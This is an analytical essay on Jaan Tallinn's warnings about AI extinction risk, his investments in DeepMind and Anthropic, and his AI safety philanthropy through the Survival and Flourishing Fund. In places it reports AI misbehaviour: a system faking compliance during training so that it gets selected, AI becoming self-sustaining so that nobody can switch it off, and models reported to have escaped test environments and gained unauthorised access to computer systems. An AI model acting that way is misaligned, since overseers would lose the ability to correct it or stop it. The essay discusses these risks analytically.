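# Jaan Tallinn on AI extinction risk, racing labs and funding AI safety

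## Who is Jaan Tallinn, and why does he expect AI to cause human extinction?

Jaan Tallinn (born 1972) is an Estonian programmer and investor. He was a founding engineer of Skype, the internet calling service that eBay bought in 2005, and before that he helped write Kazaa, a file-sharing program that accounted for a large part of internet traffic in the early 2000s. Since about 2009 he has devoted much of his time and money to reducing the risk that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. He co-founded two organisations that work on such dangers and is one of the main private funders of AI safety research, yet he was also an early investor in two AI developers, DeepMind and Anthropic.

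In 2007 or 2008, while looking for something to do after Skype, Tallinn found the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who argued that machines smarter than people could destroy humanity. The essays, about a thousand of them, were mixed in with other posts on a blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson, so Tallinn wrote software to scrape them, sort them by date and annotate the links. In an April 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu for the podcast Manifold, Tallinn recalled emailing Yudkowsky after deciding that he couldn't read as fast as Yudkowsky could write. They met in 2009. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an April 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tallinn said he went to the meeting to look for holes in Yudkowsky's argument and found none.

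Tallinn sent some money, but thought his reputation would help more, since people who had never heard of Yudkowsky might listen to an engineer from Skype. He convinced the philosopher Huw Price, among others. In 2012 the two of them and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, and Tallinn gave about $200,000 to start it. The physicist Max Tegmark needed less convincing, and in 2014 he, Tallinn and others set up the Future of Life Institute in the United States.

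These organisations use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Tallinn focuses most on the risk from superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The companies closest to building it are the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

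### The argument

In 2023 Tallinn was still explaining the danger by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans, not chimpanzees, decide what happens to the planet because humans are more capable, and AI researchers are working hard to remove that advantage. He saw no reason for AI to stop at human level. He also rejected the idea, which he has met most often in Asia, that machines will grow more competent until they become conscious and then join society as a new kind of person. He expects them to become extremely competent and take control of the future, probably without being conscious.

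By 2026 he was emphasizing what he calls self-sustaining AI, which can maintain its infrastructure and improve itself without human help. He told Hsu on Manifold that people can control AI today mostly because it lacks certain abilities. It cannot build or repair the machines it runs on, so somebody can always switch them off. But AI companies are trying to produce cognitive ability, and AI is not going to get worse, so he expects this safeguard to disappear. Replacing it with something better would take research, and Tallinn sees a gross mismatch in spending, with about $1 trillion a year going to AI infrastructure and less than $1 billion to safety, though he concedes that the safety figure depends on what one counts.

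Commercial pressure drives labs to develop the abilities that AI still lacks. A lab moves faster if it uses its best model to build the next one, so every lab has a motive to do so. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round. Tallinn's everyday examples are coding agents, which write software for training the next model, and AI tools that help design the next generation of chips. He argues that any process that speeds itself up grows exponentially, as an epidemic does when more viruses cause more infections. Eventually, software inside a single data centre might improve itself without waiting for new hardware.

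He called the coding example simple but not fully correct, since coding is only part of the work. A quantity that grows in proportion to its size grows exponentially, but each improvement to an AI system may also be harder to find than the last. The interview contains no argument that the feedback would outpace this growing difficulty.

People struggle to imagine a machine improving itself, so Tallinn asks them to imagine an AI company that hands more and more of its work to its own models. The company lays off staff and eventually replaces its chief executive, and AI development continues after the last human leaves.

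His other illustration involves the whole economy. Firms increasingly serve AI, and humans become the bottleneck, so robots take over building data centres and then guarding them, until human police and armies can no longer stop the spread. Data centres outcompete farms for land because the economy no longer has much use for food, and people starve without anyone having decided to kill them. This process also reinforces itself, because as more people lose their jobs, the economy caters less to them and it becomes more profitable to replace the rest.

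Tallinn disputes the common claim that humans could simply switch off a dangerous AI, and he cites COVID as a comparison. Governments tried to stop the virus, but it is still circulating because it does not need human help to spread. He argues that an AI that maintained its own power supply and hardware would be at least as hard to stop, and would have no reason to preserve what people need to live. He points out that humans do not trade with ants or rabbits, and have driven many other species extinct while pursuing their own goals.

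Tallinn hedges these claims more than his headlines suggest. He opened the interview by saying that nobody knows how the future will unfold. He dislikes detailed scenarios because each added detail makes them less likely, so he called the story of the pivoting economy probably not very likely. His general claim could still be true, since many different scenarios could end with self-sustaining AI and only one of them has to happen. But that claim also depends on four things: that AI acquires the missing abilities, that it becomes self-sustaining, that people then fail to stop it, and that they die as a result. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

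He added the caveat that before anyone builds a system that humans are helpless against, somebody may build one that acts when it is only just able to sustain itself or do massive damage. Events might then go quite differently from what one would predict by reasoning about an all-powerful AI. Tallinn offered this as a reason for hope, presumably because people could survive a premature attempt and learn from it.

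### From an empty office to an empty planet

The automated company illustrates well how AI research could continue without researchers, but it is a much weaker illustration of independence from humanity. A company with no employees still buys electricity and chips, holds its property under human law and sells to somebody, and a court can freeze its accounts. To become self-sustaining in Tallinn's sense, its AI would also have to run the mines, the chip factories and the repair crews. Tallinn replies that the same economic pressure acts on all of those, and that a sufficiently capable AI might not need an economy at all, just as grass grows without one. However, grass carries everything it needs to reproduce in its seeds, while AI hardware depends on one of the longest supply chains in existence. Whether AI could do without that chain is an engineering question, and the comparison with grass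 is no evidence that it could.

Some of his own remarks also count against the step. Speaking to The Cognitive Revolution in 2023, he admitted to a lot of confusion about how the economy works. He said that some jobs exist mainly to make a boss feel important and that these look safe from automation. He added that regulation might hold back change so firmly that AI would barely register in economic output before catastrophe struck. In 2026 he offered human cloning as an encouraging example of a technology that companies could have made profitable but societies declined to develop. The example also shows that commercial pressure alone does not determine the outcome. Tallinn does not claim that it does, since he thinks humans will drop out of the loop unless they push back. He also allows that AI could become self-sustaining outside the economy, as COVID spread without being anybody's product.

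The Internet Governance Project (2026), a policy research group, rejects the inference more broadly and disputes that recursive self-improvement in software will produce an autonomous, all-powerful AI. Tallinn has better support on commercial pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a February review of the scientific evidence, lists economic incentives and the expected advantage of moving early among the forces that shape where companies deploy AI, including in AI research itself. It also warns that deployers may cut back on safeguards that cost money or time.

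Tallinn's comparisons are not enough to show that an AI that doesn't need humans would drive them extinct. Humans have wiped out many species, but ants and rabbits are doing well even though humans have never needed them. Indifference is deadly when the stronger party wants the same land or destroys something the weaker one cannot live without. So the argument also needs a premise about what a self-sustaining AI would pursue, and on what scale.

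Tallinn explained more fully in 2023 than in 2026 how training could give an AI system motives its developers did not intend. Developers "grow" a modern AI system, in his word, rather than design it part by part, and then run tests to find out what they have. Training selects systems by how they behave, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. The case that frightens him most is a system that recognises it is in training and does what its trainers want so that they will select it. He cites evolution as a precedent, because it selected humans for reproduction and left them with drives that served that end in the ancestral environment but serve it much less well now.

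The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had not learned what they meant to teach, and they could not have known this from its behaviour in training. The experiment supports the claim that AI systems can acquire unintended goals, but it is not evidence that those goals would be incompatible with human life. People who take the danger seriously disagree about whether they would be. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI did seize control, literal extinction would follow about a quarter of the time, while roughly half of the people now living would die. Tallinn's argument makes a stronger case that humanity would lose control of the future than that it would die out.

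### How likely, and how soon

Tallinn has become more alarmed over the years. In 2018 he was still describing AI safety research as making great progress against an unknown deadline. By April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, he put the chance of a life-ending disaster at between 1% and 50% for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. His point estimate was the geometric mean, √(0.01 × 0.5), or about 7%. He thought five or six more such increases were possible, one every six to eighteen months, and said that "at that point, we are more likely dead than not."

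The arithmetic does not quite support this. At 7% a step, the chance of disaster over six steps is about 35% (1 − 0.93⁶), and it passes one half only at the tenth step. To reach even odds in five or six steps, each would have to carry a risk of 11% to 13%. That is well within his range, but the range is so wide that it rules out very little. Six steps at 1% give a total risk of 6%, and six steps at 50% give 98%. The estimate is best read as a claim that the risk of each training run was too high to accept. He made the same point about GPT-4, saying that he could not reasonably have put the risk below 1% given what he knew before its training.

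Three years later he had stopped naming a probability of doom. He told Hsu's co-interviewer that he did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. But he did say that if he gave up working on AI risk and went dancing instead, humanity would be "like 80, 80% doomed or something". His real estimate cannot be far below that unless he thinks his own work greatly reduces the risk. On timing, he expected "years, not decades", and added that he was not 90% sure of any of it.

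*Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that Tallinn told the BBC in December 2026 that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if AI does not remain under human control. *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports instead that extinction could come within that time unless governments act to keep the technology under control. In Dina's version, Tallinn is predicting what follows a loss of control, while in the second he is also predicting that control will fail if governments do nothing, which is a stronger claim. Either way the forecast is conditional, and he made it while asking for a halt to the training of new models, which would be pointless if he thought extinction was inevitable. He made a similar prediction in a 2023 interview, saying that people would die if the world could not constrain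 large training runs, and the main change since then is in the timescale.

Tallinn says the timescale is short because AI is already helping to build AI, so capabilities grow exponentially. He defers largely to others for dates, especially to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The scenario is weaker support than it looks, because by early 2026 Kokotajlo himself gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2195.

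Some people inside the labs also think AI could cause human extinction. In September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. It also quoted his colleague Samuel Marks, who thought extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, warned the same week of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. These researchers are informed, so their agreement that catastrophe could come soon counts for something, but Tallinn made the stronger claim that he expects extinction.

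The main evidence on the other side comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that AI systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would let them escape human control. According to the report, AI agents in February 2026 still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves to new hardware, such as passing a cloud computing provider's identity checks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated the finding in August, but it relied on the report, so it adds little independent support.

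How reassuring this finding is depends on how well it still holds. The report also notes that the length of task an agent can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a pace that would multiply it by 2.7 between February and December. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Fortune (2026) reported. The finding also concerns only AI that actively undermines control. The report sets aside cases in which people lose control by handing over too many decisions, which are much closer to Tallinn's story of the economy that stops serving humans. That story doesn't require an AI system to escape, so it is no reassurance that current systems are bad at escaping.

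Tallinn is more alarmed than most people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field were surveyed before a summit on the subject. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The group was presumably more worried than most people, and its estimates cover outcomes milder than extinction over a far longer period than "a few years". Its median date for AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, was 2033. AI would need roughly that range of abilities to run its own mines and factories, so most of these respondents would find Tallinn's timescale too short.

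The comparison is rougher than it looks, because the survey asked for an overall probability, while Tallinn's forecast assumes that nobody intervenes. Someone who saw a 31% chance that governments would do nothing, and thought extinction 80% likely in that case and impossible otherwise, would answer about 25% overall. Much of the gap between Tallinn and the median respondent could therefore be a disagreement about whether governments will act.

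Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and one of the best-known sceptics in AI research, thinks estimates of the odds of AI doom are guesswork, and calls it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports this alongside estimates of 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a catastrophic outcome, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, estimates 10% to 20% but describes all such figures, including his own, as gut feeling. LeCun and Hinton are right that no method exists for calculating the odds, so there is good reason not to treat anyone's estimate as precise. But the lack of a method doesn't make a low number more likely to be right, and LeCun's ranking of AI below nuclear war is also a guess.

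Other critics question the motives behind such warnings. Dina notes that the BBC presented Tallinn's warning alongside the view that stark predictions are product hype and the suspicion that the biggest developers want rules to protect their lead. This explanation fits Tallinn badly, since Yudkowsky had persuaded him by 2009, before he invested in DeepMind or Anthropic. Tallinn told Manifold that some sceptics have a financial interest, some cannot picture a machine competent enough to be dangerous, and a few, including friends of his, have built a personal brand on dismissing the risk. But in the same interview he observed that lab leaders who acknowledge the danger find it easier to recruit talented staff, so they too can benefit from the position they take.

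## Why did he invest in AI companies whose race he condemns?

Tallinn blames the race between AI companies on competitive pressure rather than reckless people. Each developer moves faster than it would choose to if its rivals also slowed down. On Manifold he said he respects the heads of the leading labs, and that many of them sincerely believe AI could go catastrophically wrong.

Frontier labs are under financial pressure to race. A lab needs revenue and new investment to pay for its next model, and it attracts both by showing that its current model is the best. In Tallinn's account, a lab that has built something capable therefore has to publish it as quickly as possible, or it will lose customers and investors to its competitors. This is why he says AI companies "don't really have much free will". The race also pushes every lab towards recursive self-improvement, because a lab that leaves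 AI research to humans falls behind.

A small game shows the structure. The numbers are invented for illustration, and higher is better for the lab.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back.

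Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, once planned to escape the race by building a comfortable lead, then stopping and using the lead to make AI safe. Tallinn says the plan failed once OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. People and ideas move between the labs, so none is ever far ahead, and a lab that stopped would drop out while the others carried on.

The table assumes that a lab's best outcome is to race alone and win. A chief executive who thinks the race could kill everyone may value that outcome less. If racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, each lab prefers to hold back when the other does, and should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. One lab's visible restraint could then persuade the rest. Tallinn's hopes fit this version better. He likes to point out that Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called for some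 kind of slowdown at Davos in January 2026. In 2023, though, he had complained to The Cognitive Revolution that the labs talked sensibly about coordinating but never said when.

In April 2026, after Anthropic had delayed the public release of Mythos, then its top model, Tallinn called the delay the first "serious counterexample" to his view that companies will not regulate themselves. He hoped it would relieve the pressure on everyone else.

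By Tallinn's account, that delay was not quite the first. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reported him saying that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited to address safety concerns. Both delays count against the strong claim that labs have no choice, because a lab that postpones a release gives up revenue. But a lab can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the part of the race that Tallinn most wants to stop. His encouraging example in December was a case of government action. He praised the Trump administration for stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn tells the BBC AI training should pause* (2026).

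### Four players

Tallinn pictures the world as a tabletop game with four players. One is the AI companies, which have little room to move because of competition. The US government is the most powerful player, but he calls it deeply conflicted because nearly all of its economic and competitive advantage comes from those companies. The Chinese government says "reasonable and adult" things and professes to be open to coordination, but he doesn't know what lies behind the words, which makes China the unpredictable player. He leaves out Chinese AI companies, apparently because their government could restrain them if it wanted to.

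Tallinn sees the rest of the world as "asleep at the wheel". It has most of the planet's people and economic resources, so it could bargain hard, but he thinks it doesn't understand that the other players are deciding its future. He thinks things would change quickly if other countries were as alarmed about AI as Denmark was when the United States threatened to annex Greenland.

Treating the companies as one player hides the fact that they race because there are several of them. It is more useful for showing who could change the game from outside. In the table above, a penalty of more than one point for racing would make holding back the better choice for each lab whatever the other did, so neither would have to trust its rival. The American decision to stop a release suggests that even a government with conflicting interests can act when it wants to, though stopping one release is much less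 than penalising the race itself.

### What he put in, and what it became

Tallinn's first big investment in a frontier lab was DeepMind. He walked up to Hassabis at a conference and they became friends. He thinks they have known each other since about 2011. He later joined the company's board, and Google bought it in 2014. Backing DeepMind made it easier for him to invest in other AI companies.

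By 2023 he had made about 180 investments. Semafor counts more than $100 million in more than 100 startups, and describes the spending as an attempt to steer AI towards safety. Tallinn made a narrower claim to The Cognitive Revolution, saying that he invested in companies doing fundamental AI research to gain influence, not to make money. Only roughly half a dozen companies fit that description, and many of the others build products on top of AI.

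Anthropic became by far the most important of his AI investments. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Tallinn had met Amodei through Yudkowsky's research institute. Accounts differ on who contacted the other first about Anthropic. According to Semafor, Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (Forbes.kz, 2026), a Russian-language retelling of a Forbes article, reports that Amodei approached Tallinn, among others, in early 2021.

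Tallinn led the company's first major funding round, a Series A that raised $124 million. His own contribution was part of that total. He also took part in the next round, which raised $580 million in April 2022 and was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Nolan puts the company's value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day and closer to $1 trillion nine days later, so a 1% stake fell from $17.6 billion to about $10 billion. In April, Hsu had presented Tallinn with an AI model's guess that his stake was worth about $10 billion, with the warning that it could be totally wrong. Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected it. According to the Forbes.kz headline, Anthropic made him a billionaire. Even at the lower price, a 0.1% stake would be worth about $1 billion, so it is much safer to say that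 his shares are worth over $1 billion than that they are worth $10 billion. But Anthropic may not have made him a billionaire, because Semafor was already calling him one in April 2023.

### "Money that doesn't care"

Tallinn told Semafor that he invests to "displace money that doesn't care." A startup raises a certain amount, and if part of it comes from somebody who worries about extinction, less comes from people who will push for profit. He tells founders that he invests his own money and has no boss, so he won't press them to take a defence contract they feel uneasy about. Venture capitalists find it harder to promise this because they manage other people's money.

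The argument depends on how much money a company seeks, and Anthropic soon sought far more than safety-minded investors could supply. Google had put in $300 million by April 2023. The next month the venture capital firm Spark led a $450 million round, which, Forbes reports, valued Anthropic at $5 billion. The stock market listing raised $81 billion, about 650 times the Series A, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, lists Amazon and Google among the investors who gained. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, found that investors even treated the possibility of an AI apocalypse as a reason for optimism about the business. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, and funds that track the index will then buy its shares regardless of its safety record.

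So Tallinn cannot have kept out investors indifferent to safety for long, and he may not have displaced much of their money in 2021 either. Yasmin Razavi, who led Spark's investment in Anthropic, told Forbes that it was "a big leap of faith" even in 2023, when the company was two years old. If ordinary investors were still that hesitant, some of the money from safety-minded investors in the first round probably added to what Anthropic could have raised elsewhere, and so helped the company grow.

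Tallinn also wanted to be heard inside the labs. He had a seat on DeepMind's board but declined one at Anthropic, because he thought it would be a conflict of interest and would interfere with his work at the Future of Life Institute. That was scrupulous, but it gave up much of the influence he had invested to get. He argued instead for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute, whom he trusted to represent his worries.

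The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 call for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, tested Tallinn's influence on the labs he had funded. Neither Anthropic nor any of the others signed it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He complained of a "dissonance" because the labs were concerned in private but publicly avoided any step that would address the concern. He still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen.

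His influence has shrunk since. When Hsu asked whether he had helped bring about the Mythos delay, Tallinn said not directly. He explained that each stakeholder has less say as Anthropic grows, and that events move too fast for anyone who isn't in town to follow. Forbes reported before the listing that Razavi was the only investor on the board. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Creates $166 Billion Fortune For Seven Co-Founders*, the founders have kept majority voting control, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them even if they all agree. Tallinn said he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. He still has access to people who run labs, which may be worth something, but he had little to do with the restraint he most admired at Anthropic.

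He also tried to avoid speeding the labs up. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he never wanted to be a majority investor and aimed to put in "just enough to have a voice". That aim is hard to reconcile with leading a round. A lead investor normally negotiates the terms and gives others the confidence to join, so leading can help a company grow more than the size of the cheque suggests. Tallinn told Semafor that at the time he thought it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but he was also concerned that "this is proliferation".

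### Did he pay for another racer?

Many people who share Tallinn's fears now think Anthropic has made things worse. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". In *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, Constantin (2026) reports that the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. One signatory is Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn. The Center also says that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February. This matters for Tallinn's defence because a promise to stop was one of the things that could have made a safety-minded lab different from its competitors.

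Tallinn's own account of the race strengthens the critics' case. He says Hassabis's plan failed because new labs appeared, and he lists Anthropic among them. OpenAI had arrived first and might have been enough to make the plan fail, but each new lab makes restraint harder. In the version of the game where labs would like to stop together, a lab benefits from holding back only if every rival does the same. Suppose each rival is 80% likely to hold back. With three rivals, the chance that all of them do is 0.8³, or 51%, and restraint is just worth the risk. With a fourth, the chance falls to 41%, and the lab should race. These figures are again invented, but they show how even a well-meaning newcomer can make racing the better choice for other labs.

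Another charge is that Tallinn profits from what he warns against. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and another early Anthropic investor, has faced the same difficulty. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report in which Moskovitz says he and his wife invested "to promote safety, not racing". In early 2025 they moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Tallinn calls his investments in research labs adjacent to his philanthropy, and says he can do good by walking away from profits. How well that answers the charge depends on how much of the money he gives away.

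There is little sign that his stake in Anthropic has softened what he says. In 2023 he told Semafor that Anthropic was dealing with dangerous things and that he wasn't sure anyone should be. He now wants training to stop, which would probably lower Anthropic's share price, which rests on expectations of growth. But he may lose less than that suggests, because his proposal would leave existing models in use. Anthropic could keep selling its models without paying to train successors or worrying that a newcomer would overtake them.

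The natural reply to the critics is that rivals would have raced anyway. DeepMind and OpenAI existed before Anthropic, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on the market. Amodei had advanced the language models that led to ChatGPT while at OpenAI, so Anthropic's founders might have kept strengthening a competitor if they had stayed there. An Anthropic spokesperson made a bolder claim, telling Nolan that the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful.

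The reply shows that there would have been a race without Anthropic, but not whether it would have been as fast. Private files probably contain some of the evidence that could settle this. Offers from 2021 would show whether Anthropic could have raised the same money without Tallinn. If it could, his decision made little difference to the race, for better or worse. Planning documents at OpenAI and Google would show whether they brought forward training runs or launches because of Claude. If rivals copied safety measures from Anthropic and kept them when they became expensive, that would be evidence for a race to the top. Anthropic's retreat from its own pause commitments is a bad sign for this, since its rivals now have less of an example to follow.

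## How does he fund AI safety, and what has the money paid for?

Tallinn's donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024, plus $2 million for administration and grant-making software, as he reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025). That was the last year of a five-year commitment he had announced in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020). He set each year's minimum at 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. The minimum for 2021 was $14.4 million, and he gave $22 million, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022). The minimum for 2024 was $42 million. When the pledge ended, he said he would keep giving and promised at least $10 million to the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

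### The fund, the company and the donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and organises their evaluation, and donors use the results to decide where to give. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that had received the money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, set up the fund with Tallinn's support and helped develop its method.

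A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, writes the software, runs the operations, and can refuse to handle a grant. Tallinn is the main donor. He helps choose the evaluators, decides how much weight each carries, and can change the grant amounts at the end.

Some of his money bypasses this procedure. Since 2024 an Initiative Committee has made grants without waiting for applications. Its grants include $600,000 to the research group Epoch AI and $300,000 to the statistics website Our World in Data. The fund's two ordinary rounds in 2024 came to about $24 million, less than half of what Tallinn gave that year, although grants are not always paid in the year they are announced.

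### How the S-Process works

The S-Process ("S" stands for simulation) turns several evaluators' judgements into grant amounts. Each application also serves as a request for a speculation grant, which is usually paid within a month of approval. People chosen by Tallinn or by one of the fund's advisers approve these grants, and approval guarantees the applicant a place in the next round. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. This figure leaves out most of the applicants who were refused one, so it isn't an acceptance rate.

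The evaluators, known as recommenders, must at least skim every application that has a speculation grant. For each applicant, they enter a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good they think the next dollar would do, given what the applicant has already received. The curve usually slopes down, since an organisation's first $100,000 tends to matter more than its fifth $100,000. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves until the final meeting.

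Tallinn also enters curves, but his show how much he values deferring to each recommender. The software combines all the curves to simulate how the recommenders would spend the money. It also adds an imaginary recommender whose curves average everyone else's. Tallinn then makes final adjustments.

In an invented example, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $600,000 to divide among three applicants. They take turns placing $100,000 wherever they think it would do the most good. The table shows how much each of them values each applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

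| | Auditing group | Journalism fellowship | Mathematics project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 9, 6, 3 | 5, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Ben** | 5, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 10, 8, 6 |

Ana starts with the auditors (9) and Ben with the mathematicians (10). On their second turns, Ana chooses the auditors again (6) and Ben the mathematicians (8). Another $100,000 for the auditors is now worth 3 to Ana, so she chooses the journalism fellowship (5), while Ben stays with the mathematicians (6). The auditors receive $200,000, the fellowship $100,000 and the mathematicians $300,000.

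Half the money has gone to the mathematicians, whose project Ana thinks is worthless. They would have received nothing if Ana and Ben both had to approve every grant. Tallinn can change the result by trusting Ana more. If he lets her allocate $400,000 and Ben $200,000, the mathematicians get $200,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund deliberately lets one enthusiastic recommender get a project funded. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the process generally favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everybody likes. In that round, three of the twelve recommenders accounted for about $1 million of the $1,014,000 recommended for Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation. At least two recommenders publicly opposed a $667,000 grant to the biotech company Ovelle Bio, but it stayed on the list of recommended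 grants.

The S-Process's advantage over a committee vote is largest for unusual projects. Suppose each of twelve recommenders has a 20% chance of recognising the value of an odd but excellent proposal. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one does is 93% (1 − 0.8¹²), while the chance that a majority does is about 0.4%. But if each has a 5% chance of falling for a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 46%, while a majority almost never would. Recommenders talk to each other, so their errors are not independent, but the trade-off remains. The S-Process suits a field in which a bad grant only wastes money, but it is riskier when a grant could do damage, for example by helping labs build more capable AI.

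The company can refuse a grant, which addresses this weakness. It says it is most likely to object when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit.

### Where the money went

Tallinn publishes his philanthropic priorities as guidance for recommenders, who may support other work and sometimes do. Beside its Main Track, the fund runs a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, each with its own recommenders. The Freedom Track is meant to find ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and to protect free speech, privacy and self-governing territories. The Fairness Track is meant to give more people a say in AI and a share of its benefits, and to resist monopolies.

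In 2025 the fund expected to distribute $34.92 million, including $34.33 million in recommended grants. This was above its estimate of $10 million to $20 million. Applications aimed at neither freedom nor fairness received $18.91 million, or 55% of the recommended money. Those aimed at both received $10.71 million, those aimed only at fairness $3.6 million, and those aimed only at freedom $1.11 million.

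The track names are a poor guide to who directed the money. The three Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million, compared with $14.97 million for the six on the Main Track and $1.8 million for the three on the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track recommenders directed the most per person, because Tallinn valued their judgement more, because they found more to fund, or both. Much of the Freedom Track's money went to general AI safety organisations.

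For 2026 the fund estimated that all its rounds would total $20 million to $40 million. It planned to spend $14 million to $28 million of that in the main round and $2 million to $4 million on each of three themes: climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The main round alone came to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its range. The fund expected to announce the theme results by the end of November.

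Dustin Moskovitz, who also invested in Anthropic, joined the round as a second donor. The fund lists more than 110 grants, many with an amount from each man. If the amounts follow the order of the names, they add up to about $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz. That would mean Tallinn gave about as much as in 2025, and nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz.

These are some of the larger recipients. The 2026 figures combine both donors, and both columns include money that depends on the recipient raising funds elsewhere.

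| Recipient | Work | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts, including *AI 2027* | $2.04 million | $1.31 million |
| AI Policy Institute | Opinion polls and policy | $1.64 million | None listed |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Yudkowsky's institute | $1.61 million | None listed |
| SecureDNA | Screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences | $1.50 million | $0.69 million |
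| Lightcone Infrastructure | The online forum LessWrong | $1.31 million | $3.68 million |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour | $1.13 million | $1.84 million |
| METR | Tests of frontier models | $0.55 million | $2.20 million |
| PauseAI Global | Campaigns for a pause in AI development | None listed | $1.50 million |

Tallinn provided about $1 million of the PauseAI grant, which fits his recent move towards building public demand for rules. He also helps fund the AI Futures Project, whose forecast he relies on for his own dates. That is a reason not to treat the forecast and his warnings as independent, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong, and recommenders other than Tallinn backed the grants.

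The totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, plus those for the last two main rounds, add up to about $210 million since 2019. Other donors supplied part of this money, and some of it went to work that had little to do with AI. The 2026 list, for example, includes research on ageing and plans for feeding people after a global disaster.

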